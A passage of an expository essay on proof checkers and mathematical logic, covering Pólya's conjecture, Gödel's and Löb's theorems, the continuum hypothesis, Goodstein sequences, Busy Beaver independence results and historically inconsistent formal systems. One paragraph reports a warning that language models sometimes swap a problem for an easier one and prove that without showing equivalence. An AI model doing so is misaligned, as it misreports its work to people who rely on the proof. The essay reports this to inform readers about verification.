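The rule is unreasonable even for properties mathematicians care about, as Pólya's conjecture, from 1919, shows. The conjecture concerns a running total over the numbers from 1 upwards, which goes up by 1 for every number with an even count of prime factors and down by 1 for every number with an odd count. Repeated factors are included, so 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 has three and 60 = 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 has four. The conjecture says that from 2 onwards the total is never above zero.

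Brent and van de Lune (2011) recount the history of Pólya's conjecture in *A note on Pólya's observation concerning Liouville's function*. Pólya checked the conjecture up to 1,500, and by 1956 D. H. Lehmer had reached 600,000 without finding an exception. C. B. Haselgrove disproved it in 1958 without giving a specific counterexample. His proof suggested a counterexample near 1.8 × 10³⁶¹, far too large to reach by counting. In 1960 Sherman Lehman found a much smaller counterexample, 906,180,359, and in 1980 Minoru Tanaka showed that the conjecture first fails at 906,150,257, where the total is 1.

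A test of the first 900 million numbers would therefore have found nothing wrong. Spot checks among larger numbers would probably have missed the exceptions too. Peter Humphries calculated that, under some plausible hypotheses, the total is below zero for about 99.99 per cent of all numbers, using a measure that gives less weight to larger ones. A. E. Ingham had given a theoretical reason to doubt the conjecture in 1942, when he showed that it would imply an unlikely relation between the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, a central object in the study of primes.

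A PA checker rejects any proof that relies on the million-number rule. If people added the rule, the checker would accept Pólya's conjecture after a long but finite calculation. But PA can also refute the conjecture by calculating the total at 906,150,257. The Open Logic Project shows that even Robinson arithmetic derives the correct value of every expression built from numerals, addition and multiplication, and longer finite calculations work in much the same way. The enlarged system would therefore prove both the conjecture and its negation, and since anything follows from a contradiction, its checker would also accept 2 + 2 = 5.

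Not every false rule leads to a contradiction. If PA is consistent, adding only the false axiom "0 = 1 is provable in PA" to PA causes no contradiction. Testing a new rule for contradictions is therefore not enough to show that it is safe.

Deciding whether to add a rule requires the human judgement that a checker was supposed to replace. An author who cannot get a proof past the checker might still persuade its owners to change the rules by making many plausible claims, the same method that works on human readers. Derivable rules don't require this judgement, because a proof that uses them can be rewritten using only the old rules and verified by the old checker. For any other new rule, readers need to know which rules and axioms a proof used. Metamath lists these on the page for each theorem, including Wheeler's.

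### When the claim is obviously true

Peano arithmetic (PA) proves 2 + 2 = 4, so if PA is consistent, no correct checker for it will accept a proof of 2 + 2 ≠ 4. The same holds for the negation of any other arithmetical fact that PA proves, however brilliant the argument for that negation.

A proof checker rejects a bad proof even when its conclusion is true. For example, it rejects a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 that consists of that single line, justified as "obvious". Bad methods often give correct answers. A pupil who cancels the two 6s in 16/64 gets the correct answer, 1/4, but cancelling the two 2s in 12/24 also gives 1/4, when the answer is 1/2. A checker that accepted the first calculation because its answer was correct would be accepting a rule that also proves false equations.

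Gwern, in *Mathematical mistake/error-rates limit our understanding of rare risks*, separates faulty proofs of true theorems from supposed proofs of false ones. The four-colour theorem is true, but Kempe's proof of it was faulty. The theorem that Voevodsky and Kapranov published in 1989 was false. A checker would have rejected formal versions of both proofs without indicating which theorem was true. It accepts a conclusion only when given a derivation, however plausible the conclusion is. Anyone who relaxed this standard for plausible conclusions would have risked accepting Pólya's conjecture, which is false but had been confirmed in hundreds of thousands of cases by 1956.

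### The three conditions

The argument depends on a consistent logic, a correct program and a faithful statement. Step 4 assumes consistency directly. If the logic is inconsistent, a derivation of 2 + 2 = 5 exists, and a correct checker will accept it.

Steps 1 and 2 assume that the checker does what it is supposed to do. A real checker is software running on a physical machine, and a fault in either could make it accept something that is not a derivation. Tegmark and Omohundro expect inexpensive, extremely reliable hardware to do the checking, which would reduce the risk of hardware faults but not software faults.

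The formal statement must also match the claim the reader has in mind. No step of the argument mentions what C means, so it cannot help a reader who misunderstands C. Tegmark and Omohundro want people, with help from AI, to remain in charge of writing specifications. The same care is needed when an AI system translates a mathematical problem into formal language. Thomas (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, quotes Derek Jones's warning that language models sometimes replace the original problem with an easier one and prove that instead, without showing that the two are equivalent.

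## What if the claim is undecidable in the checker's system?

The argument about 2 + 2 = 5 relied on a refutation that anyone could append to a forged proof. When a system neither proves nor refutes a claim, there is no refutation to append, but a correct checker still accepts neither the claim nor its negation. A clever author therefore can't get it to accept whichever one suits them, which is close to what the LessWrong commenter of 2010 worried about. The reason the checker accepts neither is easy to miss because logicians use the word "undecidable" in two ways.

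### Two meanings of "undecidable"

"Undecidable" means the same as "independent" when it describes a single statement. A statement is undecidable relative to a particular system, and a different system may settle it.

Logicians also call a class of yes-or-no questions undecidable if no program answers every question in the class correctly. The standard example is the halting problem, the class of questions about whether a given program ever stops. If a program H could answer them all, someone could write a program D that reads a program's text, uses H to determine whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite, running forever if H outputs yes and stopping if H outputs no. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it didn't stop, so H cannot exist.

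A single yes-or-no question can't be undecidable in this sense, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which. A checker has to determine whether a given list is a derivation, and a program can decide that for every list.

The two meanings of "undecidable" are connected, though. Suppose a sound system proved, for every program, either that it stops or that it never does. A program could then solve the halting problem by listing derivations until it found one of those two proofs, but no program can solve the halting problem. So every sound system that can express statements about programs leaves some statement of the form "this program never stops" undecided.

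### Gödel's two theorems

By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, a formal system has statements it can neither prove nor disprove if it is consistent, contains a certain amount of elementary arithmetic, and has axioms that a program can recognise. It need not be sound. Without the condition on axioms, one could take every true statement of arithmetic as an axiom and leave nothing undecided, but nobody could build a checker for the result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gödel's method also mechanically produces a specific undecided sentence from a description of the system.

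Let T be the system, and let □A be the arithmetical statement that T proves A. Gödel constructed a sentence G for which T proves that G is equivalent to ¬□G, so G is in effect the statement that G is unprovable in T. If T proved G, it could verify the derivation by a finite calculation, so it would also prove □G. But T would also derive ¬□G from G, and would therefore be inconsistent.

If T proved ¬G instead, it would prove □G, although no derivation of G exists. A Σ₁-sound system cannot prove such a falsehood, but a merely consistent one can. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser removed the need to assume Σ₁-soundness by using a more complicated sentence, which states roughly that for any derivation of it there is a shorter derivation of its negation.

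The second theorem says that such a system cannot prove its own consistency. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of an online logic textbook, gives the conditions. T must be consistent, a program must be able to recognise its axioms, T must be able to construct sentences like G, and □ must behave as follows:

- P1: if T proves A, then T proves □A.
- P2: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- P3: T proves □A → □□A.

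Peano arithmetic (PA) and ZFC satisfy all three. The statement ¬□⊥ expresses T's consistency, where ⊥ is a refutable sentence such as 0 = 1. The first half of the proof above, that a consistent T does not prove G, is elementary enough to carry out inside T. So T proves ¬□⊥ → ¬□G, and therefore ¬□⊥ → G. If T is consistent, it can't prove ¬□⊥, because it would then also prove G.

### Why the checker rejects both answers

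If C is independent, neither C nor ¬C has a derivation, so any list that ends in either of them contains at least one line that fails the checker's tests, even if a million other lines pass.

The rejection is not evidence that C is false. If T is consistent, no derivation of Gödel's sentence G exists in T, which makes G true, but a checker for T rejects every proof of it.

Less contrived examples are easy to produce. If you toss a coin a million times and write down the results as a string of bits, almost certainly no Python program under 10,000 bytes prints that string, because there are far more such strings than programs that short. But *The Unprovability of Consistency* explains a theorem by Gregory Chaitin which implies that ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove this of any string. If it could, a Python program under 10,000 bytes could search through all ZFC derivations for such a proof and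 print the string, contradicting what was proved. A checker for ZFC will therefore never accept the claim, even though it is almost certainly true.

Rejection doesn't show that C is independent either. Establishing that takes a separate mathematical argument.

### The continuum hypothesis

The best-known independent statement is the continuum hypothesis (CH). Georg Cantor showed that there are more real numbers than natural numbers, meaning that no list indexed by the natural numbers includes every real. CH is the claim that no set of real numbers has a size between those two. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Continuum Hypothesis* recounts, Cantor failed to settle it, and David Hilbert put it first on his list of problems for the twentieth century.

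If ZFC is consistent, it can neither refute CH, as Gödel proved in 1940, nor prove it, as Paul Cohen proved in 1963. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Complete Idiot's Guide to the Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis*, calls Gödel's half the easier one.

Gödel considered only the constructible sets, which are built in stages, each adding only the sets that a formula can define from those already built. ZFC proves that each of its axioms is true if "set" means "constructible set", and that CH is too. Suppose someone derived a contradiction from ZFC plus CH. We could reinterpret every line of the derivation to be about constructible sets only, and put ZFC's proofs of the reinterpreted axioms and CH in front. This would give a contradiction in ZFC alone. So if ZFC is consistent, ZFC plus CH is also consistent.

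Cohen invented forcing, a technique that enlarges a universe of sets instead of restricting it. He used it to add so many new real numbers that an intermediate size appeared. Again, anyone who found a contradiction in ZFC plus ¬CH could convert it into one in ZFC.

Two people could therefore use checkers that differ in one axiom, so that one accepts a one-line proof of CH and the other a one-line proof of ¬CH. If ZFC is consistent, neither person will ever run into a contradiction. Both systems also prove exactly the same statements about natural numbers as ZFC does, because neither restricting attention to constructible sets nor forcing changes the natural numbers. An author who persuaded somebody to adopt either axiom would gain no new way to prove a false equation.

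A checker can accept a proof that a statement is independent even though it can't accept a proof of the statement itself. Cohen's work also covered the axiom of choice, which is independent of the other axioms of ZFC. According to UA.NEWS's *AI has deciphered 1,000 pages of mathematician Kurt Gödel's notes*, Gödel had nearly proved this about twenty years earlier. In September 2026, Jan von Plato of the University of Helsinki used an AI model to analyse his own transcriptions of Gödel's shorthand notebooks. He found a proof that lacked one step because of a faulty definition, though Gödel had written that step correctly two years before. Von Plato entered the reconstructed proof into Coq, which accepted it.

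### Goodstein's theorem

The continuum hypothesis is about infinite sets, and some people doubt that it has a definite answer. Goodstein's theorem is about whole numbers and is true, but Peano arithmetic can't prove it.

A Goodstein sequence begins with any number written in base 2, as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents also in base 2. Replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in base 3 in the same way, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and carry on with larger and larger bases. The theorem says that the sequence always reaches 0. Starting from 3, it takes five steps:

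| Base | Number | Written in that base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 + 1 | ω + 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | ω |
| 4 | 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first step, 2 + 1 becomes 3 + 1, and subtracting 1 leaves 3. In the second, 3 becomes 4, and subtracting 1 leaves 3 again. From then on the number is smaller than the base, so there is nothing to replace and each step only subtracts 1.

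If the sequence starts from 4, which is 2², both 2s become 3s and the next number is 3³ − 1 = 26. The next three numbers are 41, 60 and 83. This sequence also returns to 0, but the number of steps it takes has more than 121 million digits.

The ordinals in the last column of the table explain why every sequence ends. Ordinals extend the counting numbers past infinity, with ω as the first position after all the natural numbers and ω + 1 as the next. In the ordering 0, 2, 4, …, 1, 3, 5, … from the discussion of induction, the number 1 has position ω and 3 has position ω + 1. In the table, ω stands for whatever the current base is, so changing the base doesn't change the ordinal. Subtracting 1 always lowers it. For example, when the sequence goes from 4 to 26, which is 2·3² + 2·3 + 2, the ordinal falls from ω^ω to ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2. A sequence of ordinals can't decrease forever, so the Goodstein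 sequence must stop, and it can only stop at 0.

A PA checker would accept much of this argument, because the ordinals involved can be coded as natural numbers and PA proves that each step lowers the ordinal. But it would reject the proof at the line saying that every such descent ends, because no rule justifies that line. The ordinals that occur in Goodstein sequences have no bound below ε₀, and PA cannot prove induction along ε₀. ZFC proves that no descending sequence of ordinals is infinite, so a ZFC checker accepts the whole argument.

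Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that no proof of Goodstein's theorem, with or without ordinals, exists within PA. Exame's *O enigma matemático em que números explodem sem parar* (2026) presents this result as a concrete case of Gödel's incompleteness. One way to see why no proof exists is that PA can derive its own consistency from Goodstein's theorem, so if it proved the theorem it would violate the second incompleteness theorem. PA doesn't refute the theorem either. ZFC proves Goodstein's theorem and everything that PA proves, so a refutation in PA would make ZFC inconsistent.

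PA proves every individual case. The table above is easy to turn into a PA derivation, and for any other starting number a finite calculation reaches 0. But a derivation is a finite list, so it can't contain infinitely many calculations.

### Busy Beaver numbers

Turing machines connect the two meanings of "undecidable". A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with a tape of symbols and a finite number of states. A table specifies, for each state and symbol, what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. In 1962, Tibor Radó defined the Busy Beaver value S(n) as the most steps that an n-state machine with two symbols can take and still halt, starting from a tape of zeros.

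No program computes S(n) for every n. If one did, we could run any n-state machine for S(n) steps, and if it was still running we would know that it never halts. But each value is just a number, and the first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, and a year later Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove this was the maximum. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues proved it in Coq in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025). Their proof goes through 181,385,789 machines and determines whether each one halts. The general methods failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these enters its infinite loop only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps, so running it until the loop appeared was not feasible.

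Another proof assistant, Lean, has now checked the result. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Marcelo Fornet used the AI model Claude to translate the proof into Lean, except for the arguments for two machines, and that those arguments were translated within eleven days.

A Turing machine with enough states can search for contradictions in ZF, which is ZFC set theory without the axiom of choice. It generates ZF's derivations one after another and halts if one of them proves 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZF can't prove this, since that would prove its own consistency. If ZF is Σ₁-sound, it can't prove that the machine halts either. ZF also can't prove the value of S(n), where n is the machine's number of states, because one could then run the machine for S(n) steps, see that it had not halted, and conclude that ZF is consistent.

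Yedidia and Aaronson gave the first explicit machine whose behaviour ZFC cannot settle in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016). It had 7,910 states and depended on a result by Harvey Friedman that has no published proof. In the same month, Stefan O'Rear reduced the number to 748 with a machine that searches for contradictions more directly, and Andrew Wade had reached 432 by August 2025.

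Then the record fell four times between 11 and 21 October 2026. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the machines, which have 335, 254, 230 and 215 states. ChatGPT helped to find the second and third. Vladimir Reshetnikov found the machine with 215 states and formalised the result in Rocq with Claude's help. The bound also applies to ZFC, because the axiom of choice doesn't change which machines one can prove never halt.

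So the value is provable in ZFC for five states but not for 215 or more. Aaronson conjectures that it is already unprovable in ZF at 20 states and in PA at 10. Nobody knows the six-state value, and at the end of July 2026 researchers still had 1,064 six-state machines to settle.

### Löb's theorem

If PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, an author might instead leave the checker unchanged for now and use it to approve a stronger one. The author would submit a PA proof that some larger system is trustworthy, and then use that system.

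Arbital's *Löbstacle* explains why even the mildest version of this fails. Suppose the larger system contains all of PA's axioms and PA proves the larger system consistent. Any contradiction in PA would also be a contradiction in the larger system, and PA can prove this. So PA would have proved its own consistency, which it can do only if it is inconsistent. Arbital's example is an AI system that can never add axioms to its own knowledge base because it will do so only after proving that the enlarged version is consistent.

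Löb's theorem is more general. It says that if T proves □A → A, that is, "if A is provable, then A", then T proves A itself. The conditions are the same as for the second incompleteness theorem. The proof uses a sentence S for which T proves that S is equivalent to □S → A:

1. S → (□S → A), from the choice of S
2. □S → (□□S → □A), from line 1 by P1 and P2
3. □S → □□S, by P3
4. □S → □A, from lines 2 and 3
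5. □S → A, from line 4 and the assumption □A → A
6. S, from line 5 and the choice of S
7. □S, from line 6 by P1
8. A, from lines 5 and 7

The second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. If T proves its own consistency, ¬□⊥, then it also proves □⊥ → ⊥, because a false condition implies anything. By Löb's theorem, T then proves ⊥, so it is inconsistent.

*The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* presents a faulty version of this proof, which makes the theorem seem to say that (□A → A) → A holds for every A. Let A be 2 = 1. Nobody can prove that 2 = 1, so □A is false, which makes □A → A true, and so 2 = 1. The same reasoning would make every unprovable statement true. The mistake is at line 7, which applies P1 to line 6. P1 applies only to statements proved in T, but line 6 depends on □A → A, which is only assumed. Several readers struggled to find the error, but a checker would reject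 the step as a misuse of P1.

### Adding "whatever is provable is true"

The statements □A → A, one for each A, form a reflection principle. PA proves □A → A only when it proves A. Someone who believes that PA is sound will believe the other instances too, and may want to add them as axioms. Whether adding them is safe depends on which system's provability □ refers to.

If "PA" in the new axioms means PA as it was before the addition, the axioms are true provided that PA is sound. The enlarged system proves that PA is consistent, because one of the new axioms is that if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. In a slightly stronger version, the axioms state that if PA proves separately of each number that it has some property, then all numbers have that property. This version also proves Goodstein's theorem. PA can prove that it has a proof of the theorem for every starting number, but it lacks the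 step from "PA proves each case" to "each case is true", which the stronger version supplies.

If "provable" refers to the new system, including the axioms being added, then the system proves □A → A for every A, where □ means provability in that same system. By Löb's theorem, it then proves every A, so its checker would accept 2 + 2 = 5.

*Naturalistic trust among AIs* explains the difference with a parable. A young mathematician believes a theorem because her thesis advisor, who reasons exactly as she does, has asserted it. The advisor heard it from her own advisor, and so on back through an infinite past. Everybody in the chain has carefully confirmed that the previous person accepts only what has been established, but nobody has ever proved the theorem. If "provable" instead refers to an earlier and weaker system, the chain has to end with someone who proved the theorem.

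The essay considers an AI system that reasons in PA and encounters another PA program displaying a useful lemma. The system can establish that a proof of the lemma exists, but it can't conclude in PA that the lemma is true. Nik Weaver suggested letting such a system act on a conclusion if it has proved it, or proved that it is provable, or proved that it is provable that it is provable, and so on. The other program would then have to show how many layers of provability its own conclusion had. That number gets smaller with each link back along the chain, so the chain can't go back forever. Anyone with an ordinary checker can more simply ask for the derivation itself.

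### Systems without end

Adding the safe kind of reflection produces a new system that cannot prove its own consistency, so one can repeat the process, as Turing did by adding one consistency statement after another. *The Unprovability of Consistency* explains that the process can go on even after infinitely many rounds, because one can combine all the systems so far into one and start again from there. If the first system is sound, so is every system in the series. The series continues through the infinite ordinals as long as a program can describe the stage reached.

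Turing's 1939 results about such progressions at first seem to offer a way around Gödel. He showed that if a statement of the form "every number passes this test" is true, and a finite calculation decides whether a given number passes, then some system just past the first infinite stage proves the statement. In 1962 Solomon Feferman used the stronger reflection principle, the one that yields Goodstein's theorem, to show that every true statement of arithmetic is provable at some stage.

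The difficulty lies in describing an infinite stage, which one does with a program that lists the systems below it. Many different programs can describe the same stage. Turing's theorem uses one that lists the usual systems while testing the numbers one by one. If a number failed the test, the program would switch to a list that made the combined system inconsistent, so the statement "this combined system is consistent" implies that no number fails. But to know that the program describes the intended stage, one must already know that every number passes. An author could hide almost any arithmetical claim in an axiom that looks like a routine declaration of consistency.

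### Choosing a stronger checker

People who accept a new axiom are therefore choosing a new checker, and the old one can't justify their choice. In *Incompleteness ex machina*, a discussion on his blog, Aaronson (2018) wrote that settling every arithmetical question would mean adding axioms without end, and that no algorithm for choosing them is infallible. He added that, outside the theory of infinite sets, nobody knew whether any major open problem, such as P versus NP, was independent of the usual axioms. Readers of ordinary mathematics may seldom have to choose a new checker.

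Some new axioms require very little extra trust. Gödel remarked in a 1951 lecture that anyone who sees that a system's axioms are correct also sees that they are consistent, and so knows something the axioms don't prove. Someone who believes whatever a PA checker accepts has no good reason to reject the axiom that PA is consistent. Adding an axiom such as CH requires more trust, because believing ZFC gives no reason to prefer CH to its negation.

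Aaronson proposes that even if CH has no true answer, the axioms' arithmetical consequences, at least, should all be true. If the axioms imply that some Turing machine halts, the machine must really halt. His example of a failure is ZFC plus the statement that ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, so is this system, but its checker will accept a proof that the 215-state machine halts, even though it runs forever.

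The old checker can still confirm that a conclusion follows from the new axiom. If ZFC plus an axiom X proves C, then ZFC alone proves X → C, and the old checker will accept a proof of that implication. Similarly, a PA checker accepts a proof that Goodstein's theorem follows from the required induction along ε₀. A reader who is unsure about X can keep the old checker and believe only the conditional.

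The old checker can also confirm that if ZFC is consistent, it remains consistent after CH is added. It can't confirm the equivalent when the new axiom states the system's own consistency. If PA proved "if PA is consistent, then PA plus the axiom 'PA is consistent' is consistent", the enlarged system would prove its own consistency and so would be inconsistent.

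## Could the known logic itself be wrong?

The argument that no correct checker will accept 2 + 2 = 5 depends on the checker's logic being consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so confidence in that has to come from elsewhere. Several times since 1893, a leading logician has proposed a formal system for serious use and someone has then derived a contradiction in it. A flawless checker for any of these systems would have accepted a proof of every statement.

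### Russell's paradox

Gottlob Frege wanted to derive arithmetic from pure logic, and he published the first volume of his system in 1893. One of its principles was, in effect, that every condition determines a collection of exactly the things that meet it. Bertrand Russell found in May 1901 that this principle leads to a contradiction, and he described the problem to Frege in a letter of 16 June 1902, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradoxes and Contemporary Logic*. Ernst Zermelo independently discovered the same contradiction in Göttingen.

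The collection of all prime numbers is not a prime number, so it isn't a member of itself. A collection of all collections would be a member of itself. Let R be the collection of everything that is not a member of itself. Writing ∈ for "is a member of" and ∉ for "is not a member of", we get a contradiction in six lines:

1. For every x, x ∈ R if and only if x ∉ x, by Frege's principle
2. R ∈ R if and only if R ∉ R, from line 1 with R in place of x
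3. R ∈ R → R ∉ R, from line 2
4. R ∈ R → R ∈ R, by the derivation of a → a
5. R ∉ R, from lines 3 and 4 by the scheme (α → β) → ((α → ¬β) → ¬α)
6. R ∈ R, from lines 2 and 5

The only error is the principle behind line 1. Every step follows the rules, so a checker for Frege's system would accept them all.

ZFC has a weaker principle, which lets a condition pick out members only from a set that already exists. Given a set A, we can form the set R′ of all members of A that are not members of themselves. Then R′ ∈ R′ if and only if R′ ∈ A and R′ ∉ R′. If R′ were in A, we would have the same contradiction as before, so R′ is not in A. Since this holds for any A, the reasoning behind the paradox now proves only that no set contains everything.

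### Four more systems

In 1932 and 1933 Alonzo Church published a logic in which a function could be applied to anything, including itself. He hoped to avoid paradoxes by leaving some functions undefined for some inputs. In 1934 Stephen Kleene and J. B. Rosser derived a contradiction, which they published the following year. It also destroyed a similar system by Haskell Curry, who later found a much shorter proof. In systems of this kind, one can construct for any statement B a statement A that is the same as A → B. Then:

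1. A → A
2. A → (A → B), because the second A in line 1 is the same as A → B
3. A → B, from line 2 by dropping the repeated condition
4. A, because A → B is the same as A
5. B, by modus ponens from lines 3 and 4

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a similar sentence, S, which is equivalent to □S → A. This construction is harmless in PA because its condition is that S is provable, rather than S itself. The part of Church's system that only computes with functions, the lambda calculus, survived, and Lean's language includes a version of it.

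W. V. Quine's *Mathematical Logic* appeared in 1940, and Rosser published a contradiction in its system in 1942. Roger Lyndon, a former student of Quine's, had found it independently. The contradiction was a paradox about ordinals that Cesare Burali-Forti had discovered in 1897. The ordinals below 3 are 0, 1 and 2, a list of length 3, and according to a principle of Georg Cantor's, the ordinals below any ordinal α form a list of length α. If there were a set of all ordinals, it would have some length Ω, which would itself be an ordinal and so belong to the set. But the ordinals below Ω also form a list of length Ω, so the whole list would be as long as the part of it that stops before Ω. This is impossible, because no list of this kind can be as long as a beginning that leaves out some of its members.

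ZFC avoids the contradiction because it has no set of all ordinals. Quine's earlier system, New Foundations, has such a set but does not have Cantor's principle. Forster (2026), in *Ordinals in Quine's ML and the Burali-Forti Paradox*, explains how the system in the first edition of *Mathematical Logic* came to have both. Quine wanted induction to work for every property, so he relaxed the conditions under which a set exists, and this also made induction strong enough to prove Cantor's principle. Hao Wang identified the mistake, and the second edition uses his repair. Forster reports that Randall Holmes has now proved New Foundations consistent, and that the repaired system is therefore consistent too.

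Martin-Löf (1971), in *A Theory of Types*, a manuscript dated February and revised in October, set out a type theory in which the type of all types was itself a type. He appealed to a theorem about simplifying proofs in the full theory, and consistency normally follows from such a theorem. Jean-Yves Girard nevertheless derived a contradiction by 1972, using what Palmgren describes as a variant of Burali-Forti's paradox. Martin-Löf abandoned the type of all types. Lean's logic instead has an endless series of universes, each belonging only to later ones.

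The last example comes from set theory. In the late 1960s William Reinhardt proposed the axiom that some map from the universe of sets into itself moves at least one set but preserves the truth of every statement about sets. In 1971 Kenneth Kunen published a proof that this axiom contradicts ZFC. His proof uses the axiom of choice, so it doesn't show that Reinhardt's axiom is inconsistent with the other axioms of ZFC.

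Frege's system lasted nine years after its first publication, and the others about four at most. Some of the best logicians of their time designed them. Forster writes that "Quine was no mug" and argues that beginners can't be expected to see what Quine missed. Each of the five systems allowed very free reasoning about everything of some kind at once, whether all collections, all functions, all ordinals, all types or the entire universe of sets. These examples can't be used to estimate how often new systems fail, because they leave out the ones that didn't, but they are a good reason to be wary of a logic only a few years old, whoever designed it.

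### Reasons to trust PA and ZFC

The simplest argument that PA is consistent is that it describes the natural numbers. Its axioms are true of them, and its rules lead from truths to truths, so every theorem is true. Since 0 = 1 is false, PA doesn't prove it. *The Price of Mathematical Scepticism* (2021) gives this argument and then asks who is entitled to use it. Finitists are not, because the argument needs every statement about all numbers to be definitely true or false, and they don't accept the natural numbers as a completed infinite totality.

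Gerhard Gentzen gave a different proof in 1936. He assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to each derivation and showed how to turn any derivation of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. Repeating this would give an endless descent through the ordinals below ε₀. Gentzen assumed that no such descent exists, a principle also used to prove Goodstein's theorem.

Gentzen's proof uses a system that is neither stronger nor weaker than PA, as Baez (2011) explains in a discussion below his blog post *The Inconsistency of Arithmetic*. The system combines induction up to ε₀ with primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), which is much weaker than PA and mainly deals with step-by-step calculations. It has induction along a longer ordering than PA does, but only for simple properties, while PA has ordinary induction for every property its language can express. Somebody who finds PA's complicated properties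 suspect, but can see that descents below ε₀ must end, therefore gains a reason to believe that PA is consistent. If PA turned out to be inconsistent, Gentzen's assumptions would be inconsistent too.

Gödel later found another proof, which assumes principles about functions that take other functions as inputs. According to *The Price of Mathematical Scepticism*, finitists who reject both Gentzen's principle and Gödel's should also doubt the "Googolplex consistency" of PA, roughly the claim that no contradiction has a proof shorter than a googolplex. This claim concerns only finitely many proofs, but nobody could check them all, because a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.

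The corresponding argument for ZFC is that its axioms describe sets built in stages, each new set containing only sets from earlier stages. Russell's R is never built, because there is no stage by which all its members exist. Most set theorists find this picture convincing, but it requires assuming more than the natural numbers do. Every infinite set must have a set of all its subsets, and the stages must continue far beyond the infinite ones needed for ordinary analysis.

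Relative consistency proofs show that adding a particular axiom to a system can't introduce a contradiction. The constructible sets that Gödel used for the continuum hypothesis also satisfy the axiom of choice, so any contradiction in ZFC can be turned into one in ZF, which is ZFC without that axiom. In 1933 Gödel showed that any contradiction in PA can likewise be turned into one in a version of PA without the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false. Neither result shows that the remaining axioms are consistent.

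Finally, people have used these systems for a long time. Zermelo published the first version of his axioms in 1908, and nobody has found a contradiction in ZFC since it took its modern form in the 1920s. Set theorists have also spent decades studying axioms much stronger than ZFC, and any contradiction in ZFC would also be a contradiction in those systems. They found a contradiction in one of these stronger axioms, Reinhardt's, within a few years.

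This record is still evidence from examples and doesn't prove that ZFC is consistent. Pólya's conjecture holds in more than 900 million cases before it fails, and a contradiction in ZFC might need a longer derivation than anyone has written. The record is better evidence than a random search would be, because logicians know how earlier systems failed and have looked for the same faults in ZFC.

### Voevodsky's doubts and Nelson's claim

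A few eminent mathematicians have doubted the consistency of PA, including Voevodsky (2010) in *What if Current Foundations of Mathematics are Inconsistent?*, a lecture at the Institute for Advanced Study. According to *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018), he said he seriously suspected that somebody might one day find a contradiction in PA. Logicians argued about how strong a claim he meant to make. Ostrum (2011), in *comment on the video of the lecture by Voevodsky at IAS*, quotes Curtis Franks, who understood Voevodsky to be treating the inconsistency of PA as the most likely explanation of Gödel's theorem. Ostrum replied that the three choices Voevodsky had offered didn't seem to cover all the possibilities.

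Gödel's theorem is weak evidence that PA is inconsistent, because if PA is consistent, we should expect to find no proof of its consistency within PA. Finding such a proof would show that PA is inconsistent.

Edward Nelson, a mathematician at Princeton, had a more specific objection to induction. Suppose that 0 has a property, and that the successor of any number with the property has it too. Then three uses of modus ponens prove that the numeral SSS0 has the property, without an axiom of induction. The axiom, however, applies to every number, including those given by expressions such as towers of exponents. Mathematicians assume that any such expression can be reduced to a numeral in enough steps. In *Inconsistency of Primitive Recursive Arithmetic* (2015), published after his death, Nelson objects that the number of steps can in general be stated only with expressions of the same kind,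 so the justification is circular. He accepted that if a completed infinity of all numbers existed, PA's axioms would be true of it and PA would be consistent.

In September 2011 Nelson went beyond doubting the usual justification for PA and announced that he could prove PA, and even a small part of PRA, inconsistent. Baez posted the news on 27 September, and the mathematician Terence Tao found a mistake in Nelson's outline the same day.

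The outline relied on Chaitin's theorem about strings that no short program can print. In the proof, the program that searches through derivations must itself be shorter than the limit on program length. Nelson could not assume that his whole system was consistent, so he considered only derivations up to some bound on their complexity. His argument needed a huge number of these bounds.

Tao pointed out that a program restricted to a bound has to contain that bound. There are so many bounds that some are too complicated to write down within the length limit, which makes the program too long for Chaitin's theorem to apply. An unrestricted program is short enough, but it might find a derivation beyond the bound. In that case, a contradiction follows only if the entire system is assumed to be consistent, which the system cannot prove.

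Nelson disagreed at first, but after two more explanations from Tao he answered on 1 October: "You are quite right, and my original response was wrong." Nelson (2011), in *inconsistency of P*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, also credited Daniel Tausk, who had found the error independently. Nelson withdrew the claim but added that the consistency of PA "remains an open problem". The logician Raatikainen (2011), in *inconsistency of P*, doubted that Tao and Tausk had located the true flaw, because some of their statements about Chaitin's theorem seemed false to him.

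Nelson soon resumed work and in 2013 thought he had repaired the argument. Sam Buss and Tao examined the new plan in an afterword to the posthumous paper. They found that the first stage of its main argument worked, but later stages again seemed to assume the consistency of the system in question. Both said they believe PA is consistent.

Nelson intended to finish by deriving a contradiction and having a computer check the derivation. He wrote a program to do this, and it checked the early theorems in his unfinished manuscript. The test was fair, because if PA is inconsistent, some finite derivation will show it, and anyone can check that derivation without judging Nelson's views about infinity. Nobody has produced one. Paul Christiano's willingness to risk the universe on PA may be extravagant, but the consistency of PA is one of the safest assumptions behind a checker.

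### The strength of Lean's logic

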